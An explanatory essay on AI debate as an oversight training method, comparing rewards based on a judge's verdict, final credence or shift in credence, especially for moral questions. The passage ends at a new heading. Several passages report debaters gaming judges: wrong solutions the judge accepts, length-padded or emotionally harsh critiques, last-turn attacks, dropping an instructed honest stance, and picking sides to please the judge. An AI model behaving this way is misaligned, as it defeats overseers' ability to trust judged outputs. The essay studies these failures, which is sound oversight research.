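# Rewarding AI Debaters on Moral Questions: the Judge's Verdict or the Change in the Judge's Confidence

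## AI debate and the judge's part in it

AI debate is a method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI debaters argue against each other in front of a judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge's response to the argument sets the reward that trains the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

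Irving and colleagues were trying to fix a weakness in training from human feedback, in which a person scores what a system has done and the system learns to do more of what scores well. This works when people can recognise good work that they could not produce. For example, a person who can't program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it did one. The training stops working when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. The researchers suggested having a second AI system point out the flaw, and then letting the first one reply.

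### The protocol

The simplest version has five parts:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has reason only to raise its own chance of winning.

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are normally two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at Go. Equal strength matters because a much stronger debater might get away with lies that its opponent could not refute.

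Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The debaters have followed a single line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to settle, without listing all the merits of Alaska and Bali. If both are good at the game, the line they end up on is evidence about how the other lines would have gone. A single game of Go between strong players is informative in the same way, even to an amateur who could not have found any of the moves. After training, the debate is optional, and the model can just give its opening answer.

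AI debate depends on the claim, as Irving and colleagues put it, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false answer consistent with everything else the judge can check, while an equally able opponent looks for inconsistencies. If the claim holds, honest answers win more often, and training pushes both debaters towards honesty without anyone having to tell them what the truth is. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether it holds is an empirical question for each setting. In their very small first test, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games.

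### Everything passes through the judge

During training, a debater produces an argument and receives a score from the judge, and training adjusts the debater's parameters to make high-scoring arguments more likely. Truth, fairness, good sense and anything else the designers care about influence this process only to the extent that they affect what the judge does. The debater will therefore also learn to exploit weaknesses in how the judge evaluates arguments.

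In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model acted as judge. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. In the debates, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not to set rewards.

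Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising during training while the share of problems it got right fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. With a critic, accuracy peaked somewhat higher (about 74.7% against 72.6%) and held up through many further training steps. But the critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. A cap of 150 words or fewer restored the balance between solver and critic. So an opponent does help, at least in mathematics, but the judge still has weaknesses that the designers had to keep the critic from exploiting.

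To find out how much the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system or human expert argues for one answer and nobody argues back. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison. Judges answered hard questions about short stories they had not read, relying on experts who had. In a consultancy, the judge could question the consultant, who had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of ordinary human feedback, where a single system talks to a person who cannot tell whether it is being honest. With human experts, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 as the expert, judges did about equally well in both formats, which may only mean that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing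 or deceiving.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how human bias affects this kind of oversight, describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with more persuasive consultants and became less accurate as a result. The latest test with human judges also favours debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When weaker AI models were the judges, debate raised accuracy in some settings and lowered it in others.

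### Why moral questions are harder

All of those percentages depend on an answer key. Michael and colleagues knew which answer the story supported, and Kenton and colleagues knew the solution to each problem, so they could tell whether a judge was right. Nobody has an answer key for moral questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat or whether a doctor may help a patient to die. No measurement settles such questions, and no group of experts has the authority to settle them for everyone else.

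This is true even if moral questions have objectively correct answers. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, leave open whether they do, and observe that either way, nobody can yet use objective goodness as a training target. They instead discuss aiming for the answer a person would give after shedding their biases, learning everything relevant and thinking for as long as they liked, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. That is a reasonable target, but nobody can look up that answer either.

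Without an answer key, debate is hard to test in the area where it would be most useful. Irving and Askell point out that developers who had a separate source of truth would train on it directly, while those without one cannot measure whether debate found the right answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, raise the same objection to any use of debate in contested domains. Irving and Askell advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and working up to value-laden ones. They also saw a partial way round the problem in a study where economists sent employers about 5,000 résumés and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call back, but most people would agree that the name should have made no difference. A debate about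 such a résumé would therefore visibly fail if the name changed the verdict, even though no one could say which verdict was correct. Many moral questions do not allow this kind of check.

The claim about lies is also less clear on moral questions. When an experiment has an answer key, the liar is the debater who has to defend the wrong answer, but a moral question may have no wrong answer to assign. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates and consultancies on 145 contested questions, most of them from collections of moral dilemmas. They could not compute the judge's accuracy, and they defined lying by what the debater believes. Before the debates, they established which side each of four AI models consistently took. They then described to each model a judge whose outlook conflicted with that side,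 and asked which position the model would rather defend. The models tended to pick the one that suited the judge. The actual judge, another AI model instructed to stay objective, found debaters more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which gives the original hope some support. But when a different model compared the arguments in pairs, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as higher in quality.

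Moral debates can also end differently. The vacation debate ended at a fact about passports. A debate about eating meat involves facts too, such as whether fish feel pain or how a vegetarian diet affects a child's health, and the debaters can investigate those in the usual way. But they may agree on all the facts and still differ over how much an animal's suffering counts against a person's pleasure in eating it. The judge then has nothing left to check and can only weigh one against the other, relying on their own prior convictions.

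Judges bring convictions to a debate. Michael and colleagues chose obscure science fiction partly to avoid this, and in 91% of their debates the judge began within five points of fifty-fifty. Few people would start that undecided on a moral question such as euthanasia. Irving and colleagues raised the problem early on. A debater may open with a false claim that the judge already believes, and the opponent's best reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. They thought it was easy to doubt that debate would carry over from telling cats from dogs to complex moral questions, and they listed experiments on moral questions with biased judges as future work. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once the bias is exposed could end up with unbiased debates, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would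 train debaters to confirm it, and the best debater for that judge could be, in their word, "malicious". They suspect that a threshold separates the two cases but do not claim to know which side most people fall on.

Even unbiased, well-informed judges might not agree. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions, including whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accepted or leaned towards allowing both, while 26% would allow the products but not the animals. Many of these philosophers will have heard the best case for each side. If two of them judged the same debate, they could well reward opposite debaters, and it would be hard to show that either had made a mistake. Irving and Askell expected such disagreement to survive any amount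 of reflection. In their view, an aligned system would recognise it and either choose an action that is reasonable whoever is right or hand the question back to people.

Researchers have drawn different conclusions about whether to use debate on moral questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It covers only questions about AI research and expressly excludes those involving value judgements. Even within those limits, it describes good human input as one of the hardest things to secure. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks for which methods like debate are most needed. Both positions make sense, because the questions on which people are least able to check an AI system's answer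 are also the ones on which a judge's response is the least trustworthy reward.

### What the judge can report

In the original protocol, the judge gives a verdict that names the winner but not how close the debate was. A judge can also report a credence, which is a degree of confidence that a claim is true, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who looks at a grey sky might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain this afternoon, then raise it to 0.9 after seeing the forecast. They would have taken an umbrella either way, so their decision does not show that the forecast changed their confidence.

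People can also hold moral claims with more or less confidence. A judge who has eaten meat all their life, and is fairly but not entirely comfortable with it, might give the claim that eating meat is wrong a credence of 0.2. If the debater arguing for that claim then makes a better case than the judge expected, the judge's credence might rise to 0.45. Philosophers have not settled whether such a number means the same thing for a moral claim as it does for a forecast of rain, but the judge has clearly become more confident in the claim and could say so.

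Experimenters already record judges' confidence before and after debates. Michael and colleagues had the judges in their short-story debates state their credence in each answer before the first speech and again on every turn, and scored each debater on the judge's final credence in its answer. After a trial debate about quantum computing, Irving and Askell asked the judge who was telling the truth, how confident the judge had been before reading the debate, and how confident the judge was now. Carro and colleagues asked their human judges for a choice and a confidence rating both before and after the debate. All three studies used questions of fact. Researchers can easily record all these figures and decide later which to look at, but someone training debaters has to decide in advance how to calculate the single number used as the reward.

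Whether to reward debaters for the judge's verdict or for the change in the judge's confidence matters a good deal when the judge eats meat. This judge ends the debate with 0.45 confidence that eating meat is wrong, so the verdict goes to the debater who defended eating meat, even though that debater started far ahead and lost ground throughout. The opponent more than doubled the judge's confidence in an unwelcome claim, but gets no reward if only the verdict counts.

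## The verdict, the final credence and the shift compared

Suppose a debater has to argue that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. The judge states a credence in that claim before the debate, p0, and another afterwards, p1. Developers could turn those two numbers into a reward in at least four ways:

- The verdict reward is 1 if p1 is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
- The final-credence reward is p1 itself.
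- The signed-shift reward is p1 − p0, which is negative if the judge moved away from the claim.
- The movement reward is the size of p1 − p0 without its sign, so the debater earns as much for putting the judge off as for winning the judge over.

The verdict is the original reward. Irving and colleagues had the judge decide which debater gave the most true and useful information. If the debater is rewarded with the final credence, p1, the opponent gets 1 − p1. If the debater is rewarded with the shift, p1 − p0, the opponent gets p0 − p1. In both cases one side's gain is the other's loss, as debate requires. Rewarding movement instead gives both debaters the same amount, so they share an interest in changing the judge's credence.

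Suppose three judges each hear a debate on the claim. Mara has eaten meat all her life, Tom has never made up his mind, and Ines gave up meat years ago.

| | Mara | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior credence (p0) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Final credence (p1) | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Verdict reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final-credence reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Signed-shift reward | +0.25 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
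| Movement reward | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Signed shift in log-odds | +1.19 | +0.20 | −0.81 |

The verdict reward gives the debater nothing for Mara, whom it moved the most, and the full reward for Ines, whom it moved the wrong way. The final-credence reward is graded, but it ranks Ines first and Mara last, mostly because of what they believed before the debate. The signed-shift reward reverses that order. A reward for movement in either direction gives the debater twice as much for moving Ines the wrong way as for moving Tom slightly the right way.

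The last row of the table uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Mara's odds rise from 1:4 to 9:11, a factor of about 3.3. Tom's rise by a factor of 1.2, and Ines's fall from 9:1 to 4:1, a factor of 0.44. The shifts in the table are the logarithms of these factors. If a judge updates correctly on a question of fact, the factor measures the strength of the evidence, which is the main reason to use this scale. The scale also makes Ines's loss look more serious, because Mara gained two and a half times what Ines lost in plain credence but only about one and a half times as much in log-odds.

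Log-odds also have no upper limit. Moving a judge from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the reward, more than three times as much as Tom's change of mind adds. A judge who reported a credence of exactly 1 would give the debater an infinite reward, so anyone training on log-odds has to cap them.

### Subtracting the prior does not change the best argument

The signed shift is plainly the best of the four as a description of how well the debater did. This doesn't show that it is also the best reward to train on, or that training on the final credence would teach debaters to rely on what judges already believe instead of trying to persuade them.

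Suppose the developers choose the question, the side and the judge, and the judge states p0, all before the debater writes anything. The debater then can't affect p0. If one argument would leave Mara at 0.45 and another would leave her at 0.30, the first earns 0.15 more under the final-credence reward. Under the signed shift, the arguments earn 0.25 and 0.10, and the difference is still 0.15 because Mara's p0 of 0.20 is subtracted from both.

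The same is true of a whole training run. Call the debater's way of arguing its policy, π, and let E stand for the average over all the questions, sides and judges that the developers have lined up. Then:

E[p1 − p0 | π] = E[p1 | π] − E[p0]

The last term doesn't depend on π, because the developers fixed it before the debater took part. The two rewards therefore differ by a constant, so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other. The same holds for the opponent, so the game between them has the same equilibria under either reward. The proof also works with log-odds in place of credences, so the final log-odds and the shift in log-odds have the same optimum.

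The proof covers only subtraction, and switching from plain credence to log-odds can still change which argument scores higher on average. For example, one argument might always leave a judge at 0.60, while a riskier one leaves the judge at 0.95 half the time and at 0.20 the other half. The first has the higher average final credence, 0.60 against 0.575, but the second has the higher average log-odds, 0.78 against 0.41.

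The proof doesn't justify rewarding the verdict either. Suppose the debater can either reliably bring Mara's credence to 0.45 or try a stunt that has a one-in-four chance of bringing it to 0.55 and otherwise leaves it at 0.20. Under the verdict reward, the reliable argument earns nothing and the stunt earns 0.25 on average. Under the final credence or the signed shift, the reliable argument earns much more on average than the stunt. Rewarding the verdict instead of a graded report therefore changes what the debater learns, but choosing between the final credence and the shift doesn't, under these assumptions.

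Subtracting p0 does reduce the noise in the reward. Suppose that early in training the debater happens to use its good argument on Mara, who ends at 0.45, and a poor one on Ines, who ends at 0.80. If the reward is the final credence, these two debates favour the poor argument. Over thousands of debates, the debater uses good and poor arguments equally often on sceptical and sympathetic judges, so the differences between judges average out, but it learns more slowly in the meantime. With p0 subtracted, even the first two debates favour the good argument.

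Subtracting p0 reduces noise only if judges hold on to their priors to some extent. The variance of p1 − p0 is the variance of p1, plus the variance of p0, minus twice their covariance. It is smaller than the variance of p1 alone only if a judge who starts ten points higher tends to finish more than five points higher. That seems very likely for moral convictions. If judges mostly forget their first opinion once the debate begins, subtracting it would add noise.

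Some training methods already remove the prior without measuring it. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran eight debates on each question and subtracted each role's average reward across the eight from its reward in each one. Suppose an AI judge has a prior of 0.20 on a question and ends four debates at 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. The average is 0.325, so the four arguments score −0.125, −0.025, +0.025 and +0.125. Using the shifts instead (0, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25) gives the same scores.

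This is harder to arrange with human judges, because a person like Mara can't read eight debates on one question and come fresh to each, as a frozen AI model can. Eight different people would have different priors, and subtracting the group average wouldn't remove those differences. Asking judges for p0 is therefore most useful when they are human.

### When the prior does matter

The proof fails if the debater can influence p0, or if developers do anything with the two credences other than subtract one from the other.

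The most important case is a debater that chooses its own side. With Mara as judge, it can start from a credence of 0.20 or 0.80, depending on the side it picks. The final-credence reward encourages it to pick the side she already favors, while the signed shift does not. Debaters often choose their own sides, as in Irving and colleagues' original game, where they state their own answers.

Movement fails for a different reason: dropping the sign gives the debater something to gain by pushing the judge in either direction.

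A developer might also divide the shift by the room left, 1 − p0, to correct for Ines having little room to move up from 0.90. Mara's shift then becomes 0.31, Tom's 0.10 and Ines's −1.00. Within any single debate, the best argument stays the best because the divisor is a fixed positive number. But one model learns from all the debates together, and a one-point change in Ines's credence now counts eight times as much as the same change in Mara's. If a style of argument works on people like Ines and fails on people like Mara, the correction can make training favour that style. It also stops the game from being zero-sum. The opponent's room to move Mara is only 0.20, so its loss of 0.25 becomes −1.25 while the debater gains 0.31.

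Some judges also misreport their priors. Mara might say 0.10 instead of 0.20 because she wants to look hard to convince or to leave the debater room to earn a reward. If she does this regardless of who is debating, the misreporting only adds noise. But if she has met this debater before and shades her report according to what she expects from it, the debater's behaviour affects p0 and the proof no longer applies.

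After their trial debate on quantum computing, Irving and Askell asked the judge to recall how confident they had been beforehand. That does little harm in a one-off experiment, but if the recalled confidence helped set a reward, a debater could gain by making the judge remember having been more doubtful than they were. Developers who want to reward shifts in confidence need to record p0 before the first speech and lock it.

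### Why factual experiments hid the difference

If every judge starts at exactly 0.5, the signed shift is the final credence minus 0.5, and the verdict goes to whichever side the judge moved towards. The shift, the final credence and the verdict therefore all agree on who did better. They can disagree only when a judge starts at a credence other than 0.5.

Michael and colleagues' short-story debates came very close to that special case. Their human debaters competed on leaderboards, and each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final credence in the answer the debater defended. A final credence of 0.5 scored −1, 0.25 scored −2, and complete certainty scored 0. Moving a judge from 0.25 to 0.5 therefore raised the score by as much as moving one from 0.5 to certainty. The score did not depend on the judge's starting credence, but this hardly mattered because nearly all the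 judges started close to 0.5 (between 0.35 and 0.65 in 97% of debates).

The same rule would give the debater −1.15 for Mara, −0.92 for Tom and −0.32 for Ines, the three judges in the factory farming debate. A leaderboard of such scores would mainly reflect which debaters had been assigned vegetarian judges.

AI judges can lean toward one answer even on questions about obscure stories. In Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a judge model that saw only the question and two possible answers picked the right one about 67% of the time. Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to argue for both answers to such questions. The reward for each argument was the gap between the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, which equals its final log-odds. The opponent received the same number with the opposite sign. Anthropic didn't subtract the judge's initial lean, and by the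 proof it didn't need to, because the experimenters assigned the sides.

In that experiment, training made the debaters more persuasive, though it's less clear that it improved the judge's answers. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when the researchers also trained the judge, but they saw no strong tendency for stronger debaters to lead a given judge to better answers.

### A training comparison of graded rewards

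Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) come closest to comparing these rewards directly, in an appendix to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, to debate the same kind of short-story questions. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human judges' decisions, and it could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

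The model first learned by imitating transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. It then generated new debates. At each of the chosen debater's turns, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate split into two branches. With two turns, each debate had four endings. The reward for a speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's side, averaged over the endings the speech led to.

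Arnesen and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of speeches using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two outputs. The usual version records only which output is better, so they adapted it to record how much better. In the table, Ca and Cb are the judge's final credences after speeches a and b, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ is a constant that controls how strongly a given difference counts.

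| Reward | Value of a speech | Target probability of preferring a to b |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | γ × C | σ(γCa − γCb) |
| Log-probability | γ × log C | Caᵞ / (Caᵞ + Cbᵞ) |
| Log-odds | γ × log(C / (1 − C)) | with γ = 1, Ca(1 − Cb) / [Ca(1 − Cb) + Cb(1 − Ca)] |
| Binary | only which is higher | 1 if Ca is above Cb, otherwise 0 |

Each of these depends on comparing two speeches that defend the same side of the same question, so a prior would cancel out. The researchers set γ to 7 for their main debate runs. If one speech leaves Mara's credence at 0.45 and another leaves it at 0.30, the probability reward gives a target of σ(7 × 0.15), or about 0.74. Subtracting a prior of 0.20 from both credences gives the same target.

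The scales do treat pairs differently. Under the probability reward, a speech that gets 0.8 beats one that gets 0.7 by as much as 0.2 beats 0.1. Under log-odds, differences near 0 and 1 count for more. (The paper's illustration, in which 0.9 against 0.1 counts the same as 0.99 against 0.9, doesn't fit its own formula. The gaps in log-odds are 4.39 and 2.40.)

To compare the rewards, Arnesen and colleagues ran one round of training with each, choosing γ so that the three graded rewards put the same total weight on the better speeches. The resulting models then debated each other. The log-odds model beat the model that had only imitated transcripts in 76% of debates, and the log-probability model beat it in 79%. Against the binary model, they won 71% and 67%, respectively. But they won only 42% and 41% against the model trained on plain probability, so the researchers used plain probability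 afterwards.

The binary reward in this experiment marks one speech as better whenever it leaves the judge more confident, even if the judge ends up well below 0.5 both times. With Mara, it would rank the speech that brought her to 0.45 above the one that brought her to 0.30, while a true verdict reward would score both as zero. The experiment therefore didn't test a verdict reward directly, but it showed that discarding the size of the difference made for weaker debaters, and a verdict reward discards more information than that.

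The comparison also measured only who won debates on reading comprehension, according to the same judge used to train the debaters. Winning more debates is evidence that a reward teaches persuasion efficiently, but Arnesen and colleagues didn't report whether the four rewards led to different judge accuracy. They did check accuracy in the full training runs, which used the plain-probability reward. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, and the trained debaters' speeches contained 96% more quoted words than before. Consultants trained without an opponent became more convincing without a similar gain in judge accuracy. These results are encouraging for rewarding final credence when the judge can look at quotations, but moral debates have less material of that kind to quote.

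They counted wins in a way that corrects for the judge's prior without requiring the judge to state it. Since some answers are easier to defend, each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides. A model won if the judge's final credence in its side averaged above 0.5 over the two debates. Suppose model X, arguing against factory farming, brings a judge with Mara's prior to 0.45, and model Y, arguing the same side, brings the judge to only 0.30. X scores 0.45 in one debate and 0.70 in the other, an average of 0.575, and wins, although the judge ended both debates thinking the claim was probably false. Like the group average, this method needs a judge who can come fresh to the same question twice.

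### The rewards in the 2026 experiments

In the debate-training experiments of 2026, the rewards mostly came from verdicts, some of which were averaged into something like a credence. Kenton and colleagues rewarded the solver with the share of eight judge votes that went its way. If the judge votes for a claim with a probability equal to its credence, so 45% of the time at a credence of 0.45, this share is a rough estimate of the final credence. At 0.45, eight votes have a standard error of about 0.18, which is not much less than Mara's whole shift. If the judge instead votes for a claim every time it finds it even slightly more likely than not, the vote share is equivalent to a single verdict.

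They also tried a reward closer to all-or-nothing, without a critic. The judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked one. The chosen solution got a reward of 1 and the other got 0. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons besides correctness. Since this setup changed both the reward and what the judge saw, the all-or-nothing reward may not have caused the faster exploitation.

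Kenton and colleagues' critic gives the clearest evidence of how far a reward outweighs the designers' instructions. One set of instructions told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but it received a reward only when the judge rejected them. The critic often conceded early in training and rarely did by the end, and this happened whether or not its instructions mentioned honesty. In their summary, Kenton and colleagues accept that a critic may lie, because they discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They were less happy with the critic's use of capital letters and its demands that the judge reject a catastrophic mistake.

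Wells and colleagues used the judge's decision itself as the reward in a zero-sum game, again on mathematics problems. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model proposed a solution and another criticised it before a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, and with the weak judge it rose further than when the proposer argued without a critic. But the critic learned to make harsh, emotional attacks, which worked whether or not the solution was right. In the version with more turns, it learned to agree at first and then attack in its last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. These results come from a single random seed, and the researchers call them signs of life.

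The proposer kept improving even though the judge got worse. One possible explanation is that the critic's attacks lower the chances of good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the proposer can still learn which solutions do better from the comparison within each group of eight debates. But if the judge rejects all eight, every solution gets the same score and the proposer learns nothing from that group.

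A verdict reward would run into this problem with Mara. Eight arguments that leave her credence between 0.20 and 0.45 would all earn zero, so training would treat the worst of them the same as the best. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a milder form of the problem. The researchers wanted to select the best of many solutions according to a judge model. If the judge voted five times on each solution, many might tie at five out of five, so they instead used the probability that the judge gave to answering "yes", which is a final credence.

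Their method imitates training by selecting winners from a large pool instead of changing the model. On ten programming questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best reduced accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Selecting stronger critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy. The conclusions about the critic held when Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before answering and took eight votes. A vote share can evidently replace a credence when the judge is unsure enough for its votes to vary.

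Some of a judge's mistakes also do more harm in training than others. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a weak judge's verdict on a program or a logic puzzle would make a good reward, without training any debaters. Debate improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer bad answers than when the proposer argued alone, and rejected good answers about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider this the right trade for training, because approving a bad answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the judge tended to summarise the critic's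 objection as one more opinion.

Matching the reward to the theory may not be enough, either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on a related game in which an estimator evaluates competing provers. They designed the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions and still report that the incentives failed.

All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues expect value judgements to be harder, because an AI judge may struggle much more to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive or flattering ones. In their debate-training runs, neither Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues nor Anthropic rewarded debaters for the change from the judge's stated prior.

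### Whether an honest judge teaches debaters anything

So far the judge has simply reported what they think, but this can make for poor training. If one debater argues brilliantly for a claim that the judge still finds unlikely, and another argues badly for a claim that the judge accepts anyway, an honest verdict rewards the second debater. People who judge school debating competitions try to set their own opinions aside for this reason. Otherwise, on familiar issues, they would often reward the speaker they already agreed with instead of the better one.

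Honest judges also have no particular reason to punish lies. Catching a debater in a falsehood may provide very little evidence about which answer is right, so a judge who cares only about the answer can leave it unpunished. Debaters trained by such a judge have little to gain from exposing each other's lies, although debate is supposed to work through such exposure.

The trouble shows up both early and late in training. For example, a judge might be able to add only two numbers at a time, while the debaters must establish the sum of a long list. A debater should split the list in half, state the sum of each half, and let the opponent challenge whichever half looks wrong. Early in training, the debaters make false claims so often that the judge has no reason to believe anyone's sum of a half, and a debater gains nothing by offering one. Late in training, if the first speaker has become reliably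 honest, the judge expects any objection from the second speaker to be a lie and ignores it. The first speaker can then stop justifying its claims, because the judge no longer rewards it for doing so.

Simple fixes create new problems. If the judge accepts every statement that goes unanswered, debaters will compete to speak last. If the first debater to say something false loses, the safest strategy is to say very little.

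A more promising reply is to tell the judge what to assume about unchallenged statements, based on how much of the debate remains. With no time left, the judge gives their best guess. With some time left and no challenge, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each statement in a debate of the remaining length. If someone challenges a statement, the rest of the debate is about that statement. Under this rule, a debater who offers reasons beats one who offers none, and one who offers false reasons gives the opponent something to attack. The assumption is false at the start of training, when debaters let nonsense go unchallenged. Even at the end of training, it's unclear how much a judge should conclude from a claim's ability to survive a debate of a given length. Assigning sides at random on a yes-or-no question also helps, because the judge then has no reason to trust the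 first speaker more than the second.

A graded reward answers part of the objection. Mara can still think that eating factory-farmed meat is probably acceptable and report 0.45, which gives the debater credit for what it achieved without her pretending to be undecided. But if she has heard all the arguments before and honestly stays at 0.20, a brilliant case and a dull one both earn zero once the prior is subtracted. Her credence may also stay the same when the debater catches the opponent in a lie.

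The rule about unchallenged statements is also harder to apply to her. It relies on a challenge leading to something the judge can settle, such as the sum of two numbers, and a dispute over how much an animal's suffering counts may never lead to anything of that kind.

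## What a credence in a moral claim could be

A shift in Mara's credence from 0.20 to 0.45 is worth rewarding only if both numbers measure the same thing. When a judge reports being 70% confident that something is wrong, the number could express at least four things:

- how confident the judge is that the claim is true, which is what the rewards are meant to use
- how wrong the act seems
- how firmly the judge holds the view, meaning how little it would change with new information or more thought
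- how much the judge cares about acting on it

The philosopher Michael Smith distinguished the first three in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002) and called them certitude, importance and robustness. Lenman separated out the fourth in his reply to Smith, *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003).

Each can change without the others. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a person who doubts that they have a strong reason to save a stranger's two children at the cost of their own child's life, but is quite sure that they have a weak reason to satisfy their own whims. Someone whose strong opinions follow whichever newspaper they last read is confident without being firm. Someone else may give very little credence to the claim that insects have rights, read a great deal about it, and end up with the same credence, now much harder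 to change. People who become depressed may stop caring about doing what is right without becoming less sure what it is.

Suppose the debater argues only that factory farming would be terrible if it were wrong. Mara had assumed it would be a small wrong, like dropping litter. The debater describes how the chickens live and how many of them she will eat in her lifetime. She comes to agree that if their suffering counts for much, factory farming is among the worst things people do. She still thinks it probably doesn't count for much, she is as open to persuasion as before, and she cares no more about acting on her moral views. Only the importance has changed, so her credence is still 0.20 and the debater gets no reward.

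But the question now feels weightier to Mara, and she can express that only through a single number. If she says 0.45, the debater receives 0.25 for changing something other than her credence, and training will favour debaters that dwell on how terrible things would be. Rewarding the final credence doesn't help, because the mistake is in p1. Developers could instead ask her how likely it is that the act is wrong and, separately, how wrong it would be if so, and reward only the answer to the first question. That relies on her keeping the two apart, which depends partly on how the questions are worded, as in opinion surveys.

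### If moral claims are true or false

According to cognitivism, moral judgements are beliefs that can be true or false, so a person can have a credence in a moral claim just as they can in the claim that it will rain. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she is unsure whether buying the meal is morally permissible because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

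Mara's uncertainty is partly of this kind and partly about facts. Suppose she thinks that eating factory-farmed chicken is wrong if and only if chickens suffer badly and their suffering outweighs her pleasure. Her credence that they suffer badly is 0.5, and her credence that their suffering outweighs her pleasure, assuming they do suffer badly, is 0.4. Her credence that eating the chicken is wrong is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.20. A debater who presents evidence about chickens' brains and raises the 0.5 to 0.9 brings her to 0.36. A debater who argues that such suffering would outweigh her pleasure and raises the 0.4 to 0.9 brings her to 0.45. A cognitivist can reward both shifts on the same scale, since both are changes in the probability of the same claim.

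That still doesn't make the number precise. MacAskill and colleagues say that nothing in their book depends on the exact values of credences, and that they could have used imprecise ones. In training, however, the reward depends on the exact values. If Mara can honestly say only that her credence is between 0.1 and 0.3, a shift of 0.05 may just mean that she picked a different point in that range.

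Cognitivism also doesn't guarantee that any moral claims are true. Error theorists hold that moral judgements are beliefs about facts that don't exist, so every claim that something is wrong is false. If they are right, Mara's 0.20 is a coherent credence but too high, and a judge who knew this would report 0 in every debate about whether something is wrong.

### If moral judgements are more like desires

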